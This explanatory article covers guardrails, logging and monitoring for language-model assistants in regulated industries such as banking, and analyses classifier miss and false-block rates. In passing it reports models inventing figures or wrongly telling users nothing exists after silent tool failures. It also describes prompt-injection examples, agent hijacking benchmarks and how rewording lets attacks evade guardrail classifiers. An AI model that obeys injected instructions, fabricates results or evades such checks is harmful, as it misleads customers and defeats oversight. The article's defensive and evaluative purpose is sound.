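# Guardrails, logging and monitoring for language models in regulated industries: what they guarantee and why warnings are not enough

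## How a guarded and monitored language model is put together

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Banks, hospitals, insurers and law firms use such models to answer customers' questions, summarize files and draft documents. The output tends to read well whether or not it is correct. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

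Firms build guardrails and logging around the model. A guardrail is software outside the model that inspects an input, an output or an action and can block it, change it or escalate it to a person. Its policy is the rule it enforces, stated as what the firm forbids. A log is a stored record of events, such as prompts, answers and guardrail verdicts. Many assistants also show a warning near the chat window, which is a reminder to check the answers and does not block anything.

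Our example is a hypothetical retail bank whose customer assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, 1% of which contain a materially wrong statement, meaning one that could change what a customer pays, signs or misses. Both numbers are assumptions, but data from a live system gives them some support. Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments by chatting with an assistant. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 50,000 users, about 80,000 transactions a month, and hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the production logs. The bank tolerates up to 2% in answers to general questions and 0.5% in payments, so 1% falls between its two limits. The comparison is rough because some hallucinations are harmless and the developers could count only those they noticed.

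### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer of the example bank asks whether paying off a mortgage early incurs a fee and, if it doesn't, wants 5,000 moved from savings toward the mortgage. Under *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for organizing safety checks, the system has to make four decisions: whether to admit the message, where to route it, what evidence to supply, and whether to release the answer.

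The message first reaches an input filter. At Ryt Bank, this is a specially tuned version of the bank's own language model. It returns, in a fixed format, a label of safe or unsafe, the category of violation, and a reply for the customer. It screens for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its instructions), harmful requests and demands for other people's data. An input guardrail can also alter a message, for instance by masking a card number, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains for the chip company's library, NeMo Guardrails. The mortgage question correctly passes the filter, but the filter does not affect whether the answer will be right.

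Next, a router picks the part of the system that will handle the message. Ryt Bank's router assigns each message one intent, such as payment, account inquiry or general question, and can ask the customer to clarify. If a message contains both a question and an instruction, the router may lose one of them. Suppose it takes the question first and keeps the instruction for later.

The model did not learn the bank's current fee schedule in training, so other software has to find it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the sequence Chua and colleagues describe, the model first rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own. If a customer who has been discussing favorite payees asks only "How many can I save?", the rewriting adds the missing noun. The software then turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, fetches the stored passages whose numbers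 are closest, and ranks them again by relevance. The search may return a passage about a different mortgage product, last year's fee schedule, or nothing useful. Retrieval guardrails can drop passages that are irrelevant or come from untrusted documents, but they will usually let through an old schedule that is still in the trusted collection, so whoever maintains the collection has to remove it.

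The software now joins the question, the passages and a set of instructions into one prompt. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt of a question-answering model that runs at more than 40 financial institutions. The prompt numbers the sources and instructs the model to answer only from them, cite at least one, and say "I don't know" if none is relevant. Such instructions are more text for the model to process, and models differ in how closely they follow them. On 258 banking questions, some of which the passages could not answer, the untuned model declined to answer 4.3% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 20.2%, and the tuned model 12.0%. In a comparison of training methods, only 56% of the best version's refusals were correct.

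Hallucinations arise during the model call. For example, the passage may give a fee for the first five years, but the answer states that there is no fee. Such an answer lacks groundedness, which means support in the documents the model received. A grounded answer can still be false if it faithfully follows an outdated document. The output filter is responsible for catching ungrounded answers.

To prepare the transfer, the model needs a tool, another program that acts on a structured request. The request could contain the wrong recipient or amount. Ryt Bank's payment component extracts the recipient, bank, account identifier, amount and reference. A validator checks these fields against local banking rules, and the bank's back end then checks the balance, applies transfer limits and screens for money laundering.

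The output filter is the last check before the customer sees the answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, uses it to stop policy violations, leaks of confidential information and claims to abilities the assistant does not have, even when an attack has already influenced the model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) defines an output guardrail as a classifier that judges an answer together with the question. A filter given only those two texts can find abuse or leaked data, but to catch the invented fee waiver it would also need the fee schedule to compare the answer with.

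The customer reads a false statement that there is no fee. The warning appears nearby, above a summary of the transfer with buttons to approve, decline or edit it. These buttons make the customer a human-in-the-loop, a person who reviews and approves an action before it takes effect. Malaysian rules require the user to explicitly act on every transfer. Chua and colleagues credit this step, together with the field checks and the guardrails, with keeping hallucinations from affecting payments. That is plausible for a wrong amount, but it does not help with the fee, because every field in the summary is correct and the customer approves the transfer relying on the false statement. Only the warning addresses that statement, and it works only if the customer then checks the fee.

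The last step is the log entry. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for 2026 from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check outputs regularly. If the log holds the answer but not the retrieved passages, it will not show whether the model misread the fee schedule or received the wrong one. A trace, the linked record of every step behind one answer, should include those passages. A reviewer may read the conversation some days later if it is in the sample.

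### Kinds of guardrail

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places where a guardrail can be applied: the input, the retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, the tool calls and the output. Input and output are the most common. Developers choose the method of checking separately from the place.

The simplest method is a pattern rule, which searches text for a fixed form. The TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator, an open-source tool from the software company Red Hat, includes patterns for social security numbers, credit card numbers and email addresses. A pattern rule is fast and returns the same result for the same text every time. But it can't distinguish a correct fee from an incorrect one, because both have the same form.

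A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labeled examples to score text for a property such as hate or profanity. The guardrail compares the score with a threshold, which is 0.5 in Red Hat's example configuration. It keeps the language model from receiving messages that score above the threshold and replaces answers that score above it with a notice to the user. Raising the threshold lets more forbidden text through, and lowering it blocks more harmless text, so every setting has a miss rate (the share of forbidden items that pass) and a false-block rate (the share of permitted items that are blocked). Misiura, Xu and Dahlem (2025), in *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator*, present the tool as a way to reduce risk and say that developers cannot guarantee full compliance.

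A firm can also write its policy in ordinary language and have a second language model judge whether text complies with it. *Persona Guardrail* compared such a judge with a fine-tuned classifier, matching against stored examples, and a mixture of methods. It chose the judge for both input and output, citing its speed, simple deployment and the range of assistants that one model could cover. A judge can assess meaning, including whether a passage supports a sentence, but because it is a language model, its verdicts can be wrong for the same reasons as the answers it checks.

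Scripted dialogue sets the wording in advance instead of leaving it to the model. The software maps the user's message to a standard form, and for some forms the conversation follows a path that staff wrote. A bank might script conversations about stolen cards or formal complaints, but the method covers only questions that someone anticipated.

Limits on actions govern what the system may do, not how it words its answers. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, specifies which calls to each tool are allowed, which are denied and which need a person's approval. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has the model propose an action, such as a refund, and a separate program decide whether to allow it. The decision may depend on the state of the account, earlier actions, what the user has already seen, or whether someone has tried the same operation before. The program runs in Lean 4, a language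 in which a computer can check proofs, so its developers can prove that it never allows an action that violates the written policy. This is a much stronger guarantee than any classifier offers, but it covers actions such as refunds and transfers, not statements such as the sentence about the mortgage fee.

### Preventing, detecting, reconstructing

A control prevents an error if it acts before the answer reaches the customer or the money leaves the account. It detects an error if it finds one afterwards. Reconstructing an error means working out, perhaps months later, how a particular answer came about. The same software can prevent or detect errors, depending on when it runs. For example, a judge model can prevent harm if it checks an answer about a mortgage before the customer sees it. If it runs overnight on the day's log, it can only detect the error so that the bank can call the customer.

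Observability is the extent to which a system's records let an outsider work out what the system did and why. It helps people detect problems and reconstruct what happened. In IBM's *How observability is adjusting to generative AI*, a sales executive for the company's monitoring product concedes that observability tools can detect personal data in an answer but cannot keep it out.

An experiment in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) shows that verifiers and traces serve different purposes. When wrong results that looked technically valid were injected, systems without a verifier passed on a bad answer 13.2% to 17.6% of the time, while a system that verified answers and then retried or escalated never did. Removing the traces did not affect how well the system completed its tasks, but it removed the means of diagnosis. The verifying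 system's perfect score applies only to faults built from the experiment's own templates, which are an easier test than live operation.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines eight weeks of failure reports from a single agent system in live operation. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new incidents, though they blocked 87% from recurring. The most effective way to detect failures was to have a person read the output.

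### Why the same question can get different answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should in principle produce the same answer.

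Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0 instead of 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The server's load therefore alters the last digits of the probabilities. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. Thinking Machines, an AI developer, sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses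 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

Customers of commercial models mostly cannot make that change. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked 14 commercial deployments to judge whether documents on blood glucose meters met given requirements. Each of 70 requests was sent unchanged five times on each of two days. Every deployment varied on at least one request, and 12 changed a verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Eight rejected temperature 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. The quoted evidence changed more often than the verdicts. Through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests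 within a day and the passages it cited on 23. The example bank therefore cannot establish what the customer saw by asking the mortgage question again, and needs a record made at the time.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) attributes inconsistent output to model size, based on tests in which two small models were perfectly consistent on financial tasks and a large one was consistent in only 12.5% of 16 runs. Suzuki's results suggest that the server is the cause. One mid-sized open model gave 700 identical outputs out of 700 with batch-independent arithmetic, but its output varied on 58 of 70 requests when that setting was off and eight senders were active. *LLM Output Drift* also identifies a cause that a bank can remove by itself. Retrieval may return the same passages in a different order, which a fixed sorting rule prevents.

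Consistent answers are not evidence of accuracy. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) made summaries of customer feedback far more stable by having the model use a fixed set of categories, but they note that a system can repeat the same wrong answer.

### Why a successful response need not be a correct one

A web service returns the status code 200, for "OK", when it has handled a request without a technical fault, but the results can still be wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this for tool calls in *SilentProbe*. They queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size, and the service reported every call as a success. It returned 28,417 records when the query used the service's own abbreviation, "vp", and none when it used "vice_president". When the size range contained a hyphen instead of the expected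 comma, the service dropped the size filter and returned 160,884 records.

Twelve language models then worked with services of this kind. They noticed the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and in another 12% they invented a figure. Li and colleagues chose services with this defect, so the percentages do not describe tools in general. Simply listing the permitted values in the tool's machine-readable description reduced the failure from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. A firm that cannot change the tool can test its replies instead. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) presents a method that checks whether every returned record meets the filter, whether any record repeats, and whether the length of the list matches the reported total.

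The same thing happens between the bank and its model provider. Pandey and Singh (2026) found in *FailureAtlas* that when two processes served one conversation at once, the second could overwrite the first, and earlier turns vanished from the prompt. Response times, error rates and status codes stayed normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counted 53% of verifiable public incidents with AI systems as silent in this way. The true share is probably higher, because failures that nobody notices never become public.

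Business figures can also miss wrong answers. Katerenchuk and colleagues' model resolved 84.5% of queries at a large US credit union, compared with 77.4% for its predecessor. If a customer accepts a wrong answer about a mortgage fee and leaves, that query may well count as resolved.

### What "regulated" adds

Unlike an online shoe shop running the same assistant with the same faults, a bank or hospital has legal duties to its customers or patients whatever tools it uses, and someone outside can demand evidence that it met them. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so a brokerage firm that uses a language model still has to supervise its business, communicate properly, keep records and deal fairly with customers. Its supervisory system must be reasonably designed for the business it does.

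According to Suzuki, such evidence for medical devices includes compliance records that must be kept for at least ten years, and manufacturers must validate the software in their quality systems for its intended use, then validate it again when it changes. The European bodies that assess devices must document their conclusions so that people who took no part in the assessment can rely on them. Khatchadourian and Franco argue that financial firms must be able to reproduce an AI-driven decision months or years later. Suzuki built a system that can reproduce its output character for character, but notes that regulation does not require exact reproduction and that it would not be enough for validation.

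Duties can also conflict. Ryt Bank's assistant discards prompts, extracted fields and decisions when a session ends, to limit what a thief could steal and to follow the principle of holding as little personal data as possible. FINRA, however, suggests storing prompts and outputs. Chua and colleagues still describe the design as fully auditable, and they took their hallucination figure from production logs, so some record must remain after the session. If the mortgage customer complains a year later, the bank's position depends on what that record contains.

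## Four views on what makes a deployment acceptable

Before the example bank lets its assistant answer questions about mortgage fees, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. There are four common views on what is enough. The bank could warn users and leave the checking to them, put guardrails around the model and monitor its behavior, require evidence that each control works, or limit what the assistant may say and do. People disagree about which of these is sufficient, but few reject any of them outright, and several organizations argue for more than one.

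### Warn the user

One argument for warnings is that users know the most about their own task. A supplier of language models cannot tell whether a lease summary is for homework or a lawsuit, which clause matters most to the case, or what else is in the client's file. The lawyer who asked for the summary knows all this, has the training to recognize a mistake, and already has a duty to the client to get it right. Another argument is that a warning withholds nothing, while a filter strict enough to stop most bad answers will also block some good ones that a doctor or lawyer may need.

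Suppliers write this division of labor into their contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, warn that output may be inaccurate. Users must evaluate it before using or sharing it, and they rely on it at their "sole risk". OpenAI's *Business terms* make a business customer "solely responsible" for its use of outputs and for checking their accuracy. These clauses protect OpenAI from claims, so they are weak evidence that users are the best people to check outputs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) add that the company's rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties.

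In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee explained how the association's model rules of conduct apply to lawyers' use of generative AI. Lawyers must understand what the particular tool they use can and cannot do, though they need not become experts in the technology. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence.

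The appropriate amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. For example, the committee says that a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller sample of the contracts and found them accurate. But the committee does not accept boilerplate in an engagement letter as a client's informed consent to put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

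The argument is much weaker for the mortgage customer. Under OpenAI's business terms, the bank would be responsible for checking, and by issuing a warning it would shift that job to a customer with no training and no professional duty. A customer who could easily look up the fee would have had little reason to ask.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires human review when a firm uses the model to give an individual legal, medical or investment advice, for example, or to decide about someone's credit or insurance. A person with relevant training or experience must meaningfully review the output before it reaches the individual, must have authority to change it, and remains responsible for the result. The firm must also tell the individual that it used AI.

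The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to consumer-facing output. They now also apply when a bank uses the model internally to help decide to refuse a loan. Anthropic exempts internal drafting, general information and some decisions wholly in the person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim.

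The answer about the mortgage fee seems to fall outside the review requirement, because it is neither investment advice nor a loan decision. The bank would have to tell customers they are talking to an AI, but nobody would have to read the answer before the customer sees it.

### Guard and watch

A warning leaves the error in place for someone else to find. People who prefer guardrails and monitoring want to remove most errors automatically, find some of the rest afterwards, and accept the remainder if it is small enough. Banks already handle card fraud this way, blocking suspicious payments, investigating others later and budgeting for some losses.

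OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* calls guardrails "a layered defense mechanism" and says that a single one is unlikely to provide enough protection. In one example, a user orders an assistant to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Before the system can call the refund tool, the message has to pass a model that judges relevance, another that judges safety, a general moderation service, and simple rules such as length limits and blocked phrases. OpenAI advises developers to start with the risks they know and add guardrails as they discover new weaknesses.

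Red Hat's *Every layer counts* (2026) extends the idea to the machines that run an agent. It recommends a design in which "each layer assumes the one above it has been breached". For example, Kubernetes, software that many firms use to run programs across groups of machines, gives each program a credential by default. An attacker who takes over an agent can use that credential to reach other parts of the system. Most agents do not need the credential, so removing it limits the damage even if every filter on the conversation fails.

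Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents* explains that different layers also have different weaknesses. A firm's written instructions share a prompt with the customer's message, and an insistent customer can sometimes override them. Fixed rules can enforce absolute limits despite such pressure, and a supervising model can catch nuances that the rules miss.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail on the same cases. About 1,000 of the example bank's conversations each month contain a materially wrong statement. Suppose, for illustration, that three output checks each miss 20% of them. If the misses are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% get past all three, or 8 conversations. If all three checks miss the same 20%, 200 get past, and two of the checks add nothing. Some overlap is likely, because supervising models share some limitations with the models they supervise.

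Monitoring is meant to find what the guardrails miss. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the log can reveal an attack early. Sierra recommends continuous evaluation because an agent that withstood last quarter's attacks may not withstand new ones.

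OpenAI makes a commercial argument in *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), telling businesses that "governance drives delivery". The guide shows how to apply guardrails automatically to every model call, trace what the agents do, and measure the guardrails' recall (the share of violations they catch) and precision (the share of their alarms that are correct). OpenAI argues that with these checks, a pilot can reach customers in weeks instead of quarters.

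OpenAI sells models, Red Hat sells a platform that includes every layer it recommends, and Sierra sells customer-service agents. All three benefit when a client decides that the remaining risk is tolerable. Their technical advice may still be sound, but the bank should set its own limit on how many wrong answers it will accept.

### Show that it works

One view is that a control counts only if someone has tested it, the firm has kept the results, and a named person is accountable for it. The main reason to demand evidence is that a guardrail that catches every error and one that someone accidentally switched off can both go a month without complaints.

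Auditors ask two questions about a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect the error if staff and software carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether they carried it out properly throughout the period under examination. The example bank could easily prove that its warning appeared in all 100,000 conversations last month, but to show that the warning controls errors, it would need evidence that customers checked the answers they received and found the false ones.

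Financial supervisors take a similar approach. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the OCC's new term for AI. The framework directs examiners to consider, among other things, who is accountable for a system and what evidence shows that its controls continue to work (OCC, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, warns in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that firms can adopt AI faster than they develop ways to govern it.

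The argument also has support outside government. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that legal risk usually comes from context. An assistant can give misleading financial guidance or treat a protected group unfairly without using a forbidden word. They write that a firm that relies only on guardrails may be "managing appearances". They advise legal teams to ask engineers which risks the guardrails do not cover, how consistent the guardrails are, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail.

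They also make the useful point that the bank has to test ordinary questions as well as hostile ones. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can uncover unusual failures, but most users, like the mortgage customer who asked about a fee, are not attacking anything. All three authors work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial reason to find guardrails insufficient. Their article contains no measurements, so it explains why a filter could miss a misleading answer but not how often that happens.

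Evidence alone cannot settle whether a deployment is acceptable. Suppose a bank's tests show that 50 false statements about fees reach customers each month. The bank now knows how well its controls work, but someone still has to decide whether 50 is too many.

### Restrict the use

If 50 is too many and the bank cannot reduce the number, it can stop the model from answering those questions. The same reasoning applies to security. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will process. A job applicant might add invisible text to a résumé telling the model to approve it. David C argues that developers may never eliminate such attacks, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and other text. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a firm could not accept the damage from attacks that still succeed.

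A less drastic option, which David C recommends, is to limit the system's actions with ordinary software. David C also endorses the principle that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this principle, the example bank's assistant should not be able to move the customer's money while it reads a message that a stranger attached to an incoming payment.

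Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, reach a similar preference by mathematical argument. They conclude that nobody can promise a perfect guardrail for every policy, but that some policies can be enforced exactly, such as a list of forbidden actions, provided that a monitor sees every action and can stop it. They therefore prefer to control an agent's actions at the point where it interacts with the outside world, rather than judge in advance the text that requests those actions. When a rule depends on the meaning or effect of text, they want its writers to state a tolerable error rate under specified conditions of use and attack.

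Model developers also restrict some uses of their models. When a model controls equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires the equipment or a separate controller to enforce safe limits on variables such as speed, temperature or dose. OpenAI bars individual users from using output about a person to make credit, insurance, legal or medical decisions about them. In its agent guide, OpenAI also advises developers to confirm that a task needs an agent's judgment, since software that follows fixed rules may otherwise be enough.

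Fixed rules are probably enough for the mortgage question. Ordinary software could look up the customer's contract, calculate the fee and insert it into a sentence that staff wrote in advance. The model would only recognize what the customer was asking. It could still misunderstand the question, and the record could be out of date, but the model could no longer invent a fee waiver.

The assistant would answer fewer questions, so a customer with an unusual mortgage might have to wait for a member of staff and could miss a deadline. Amer and colleagues insist that firms count this kind of harm, because withholding a permitted answer is not automatically safe. Their results support choosing restrictions carefully and reviewing them when they block something people need, but do not show that any particular technology should be banned.

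### Where the views agree

None of these organizations promises a perfect guardrail. OpenAI advises developers to combine several, Sierra calls guardrails that run during a conversation "necessary but not sufficient", and David C warns buyers about products whose makers claim to stop prompt injection.

There is also broad agreement that controls should depend on the consequences of a mistake. OpenAI suggests that developers rate each tool by whether it can change data, whether someone can reverse its actions, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The OCC notes that a simple program with authority to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

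A human approval step is not enough for everyone either. Anthropic wants the reviewer to be qualified and able to change the output. Amer and colleagues say an overseer also needs enough information and time to question the output, and they reject what they call a "token human-in-the-loop".

Most of these recommendations put firmer limits on actions than on words. The views lead to different decisions mainly about false statements, such as the one about the mortgage fee.

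### The questions in dispute

The four views differ on six questions. Some can be answered with evidence, while others depend partly on law or on how much risk a firm is willing to accept.

1. Do guardrails catch the errors that matter? Burt and colleagues expect them to miss misleading advice that looks normal. Supporters of layered guardrails expect a suitable combination to catch enough of it. The example bank needs to know how many false fee statements would get through, and how many correct answers it would lose.

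2. Can a firm guarantee anything? It may be able to guarantee that software never sends a payment above a fixed limit. A promise that an assistant never misleads a customer is much harder to keep, because the rule depends on meaning. If only a measured error rate is possible, a customer or regulator who demands "never" is in effect asking for a narrower system.

3. Do records reveal failures? Monitoring helps only if someone can recognize a failure in the logs. An attack may leave a series of rejected tool calls. An invented fee waiver may leave a friendly conversation and a satisfied customer.

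4. Do warned people check? The case for warnings depends on this, and the answer may differ between a lawyer reviewing a contract and a customer using a banking app. It also matters for firms that require human review, since a reviewer who approves everything adds little protection.

5. Who answers for the harm? OpenAI assigns responsibility for outputs to its business customers. For individual users, OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or what they paid for the service in the preceding 12 months, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. Anthropic holds the qualified reviewer responsible. But the mortgage customer is not a party to the bank's contract with its model supplier, so that contract cannot by itself settle what the bank owes the customer.

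6. What counts as proof? A supplier may offer a test score, an engineer a trace, and a compliance officer a signed procedure. A high score against jailbreaks reveals little about mortgage fees. Even a good test on mortgage questions may stop being informative when the supplier changes the model or the bank changes its fee schedule.

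## How often guardrail classifiers miss violations and block permitted answers

Supporters of layered guardrails expect them to stop most wrong answers before they reach customers. Whether a particular guardrail can do that depends on its miss rate and false-block rate. For a trained classifier, both rates depend on its training examples and on a threshold the firm sets.

### Training, scores and thresholds

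*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic builds guardrail classifiers. The researchers began with a list of forbidden and permitted topics, which they call a constitution. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each topic, and software translated and reworded them for variety. The researchers then trained another language model to tell the forbidden examples from the permitted ones.

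The finished classifier gives each text a score, and the guardrail blocks any text whose score reaches the threshold, θ. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines the two error rates as probabilities. The vertical bar means "given that":

miss rate = P(score < θ | the item is forbidden)

false-block rate = P(score ≥ θ | the item is permitted)

A guardrail classifier blocks items that score above a threshold. The scores of forbidden and permitted items overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly, and lowering it blocks more of both. Ray had a small general-purpose model score 60 actions proposed by AI agents. At one setting, it missed 15% of the forbidden actions and blocked 9% of the permitted ones. A stricter setting missed 12% and blocked 15%, and the strictest useful one missed 7% and blocked 58%.

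Tuning cannot remove this trade-off. Ray shows that any given set of information has a best possible curve of miss rates against false-block rates, which no combination of models using only that information can beat. To improve both rates, a firm needs to use a model that makes better use of the text or provide more information, such as the rest of the conversation.

The firm still has to choose a balance between missed violations and false blocks. Sharma and colleagues first capped the false blocks they would tolerate, for example at half a percentage point of extra refusals on one set of ordinary conversations. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. A bank could use the same procedure, but someone would have to decide how many permitted answers it is willing to block.

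### One filter, several detection rates

Llama-Guard-3-8B is Meta's classifier for screening the inputs and outputs of language models. On Ray's 60 agent actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted actions. Ray also tested it on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack an agent that handles tasks such as email and banking. There it flagged only 54% of the 35 violations and 10% of the 97 permitted tasks. Because there were so few violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

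The drop probably occurred because Meta trained the model to recognize harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. An instruction to send money to a certain account contains no such content. It violates the policy because it came from an attacker rather than the customer.

Ray tested models on pairs of identical actions, one instructed by the user and the other by an untrusted document. A model that saw only the action could do no better than chance at telling them apart. With the context added, a mid-sized model rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs (94%). A smaller model did so in only 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the rest.

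The false answer about the mortgage fee has the same problem, since only the customer's contract shows that it is wrong.

Hand-written rules transfer badly too. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 text patterns meant to stop dangerous actions by agents. The patterns missed about 6% of such actions in the areas they were written for and 52.9% in an area they did not cover, which included cloud accounts and databases.

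### Public test prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Here are five of the ten:

| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
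|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Llama-Guard-3-8B therefore caught 85%, 54% or 22% of violations, depending on the test. A supplier could quote any of these numbers truthfully.

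Qwen3Guard-8B came first overall but lost 57 points on the new prompts. Young suspects that some models trained on the published prompts or very similar ones, but notes that the data cannot prove it. The new prompts were also less openly harmful, which would make them harder for any model.

The accuracy columns exaggerate the drop for some models. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a model that allows nearly everything scores much higher on the public set. Young's totals imply that Llama-Guard-3-8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and that its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different share of harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B did do worse on the new prompts, catching between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones, compared with about 90% in the public set. Young wrote the new prompts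 for the study, and with only 145 of them the margin of error is about 8 points, but a gap this large is hard to explain by chance.

Two of the guardrail models also answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. A firm has to decide in advance whether its software blocks or releases a message when the classifier returns no usable verdict.

Deliberate attacks raise the miss rate further. When Ray altered the text shown to 11 models without changing the underlying request, the miss rates of eight rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

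### The best case for classifiers

Classifiers can do far better than this when developers train them for one narrow policy. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, attempts to extract information about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. They increased refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier prototype, nobody found a method that worked on every test question, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

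*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges each answer together with the request that led to it. A check of the model's internal calculations, which needs very little computation, screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required. Over a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Testers found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The new rate is lower, but it is based on a single discovery.

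Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The new design probably accounts for only part of that drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older system refused 0.073% of queries.

The example bank should not expect similar numbers. Refusals were rare partly because few people ask about anything close to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmless chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model itself would have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals for general traffic. A bank's filter for misleading statements about fees would work mostly on conversations about fees, where permitted and forbidden answers look very similar. The first check, which takes little computing power, also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a bank that rents a commercial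 model does not normally have.

### What the rates mean for the example bank

Suppose the bank installs an output classifier that detects 85% of materially wrong answers and blocks 9% of good ones. These figures match Llama Guard's better result, but they are probably optimistic here because checking facts is a different task.

Of the 100,000 conversations in a month, 1,000 contain a wrong answer. The classifier flags 850 of these and misses 150. It also flags 9% of the 99,000 conversations that are fine, or 8,910. Only 850 of the 9,760 flags, about 8.7%, are correct, so the bank blocks more than ten good answers for every wrong one it stops.

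The figure is low mainly because wrong answers are rare. If 10% of the conversations contained one, about 51% of the same classifier's flags would be right. At the bank's actual rate of 1%, the false-block rate would have to fall from 9% to below 0.9% for half of the flags to be right.

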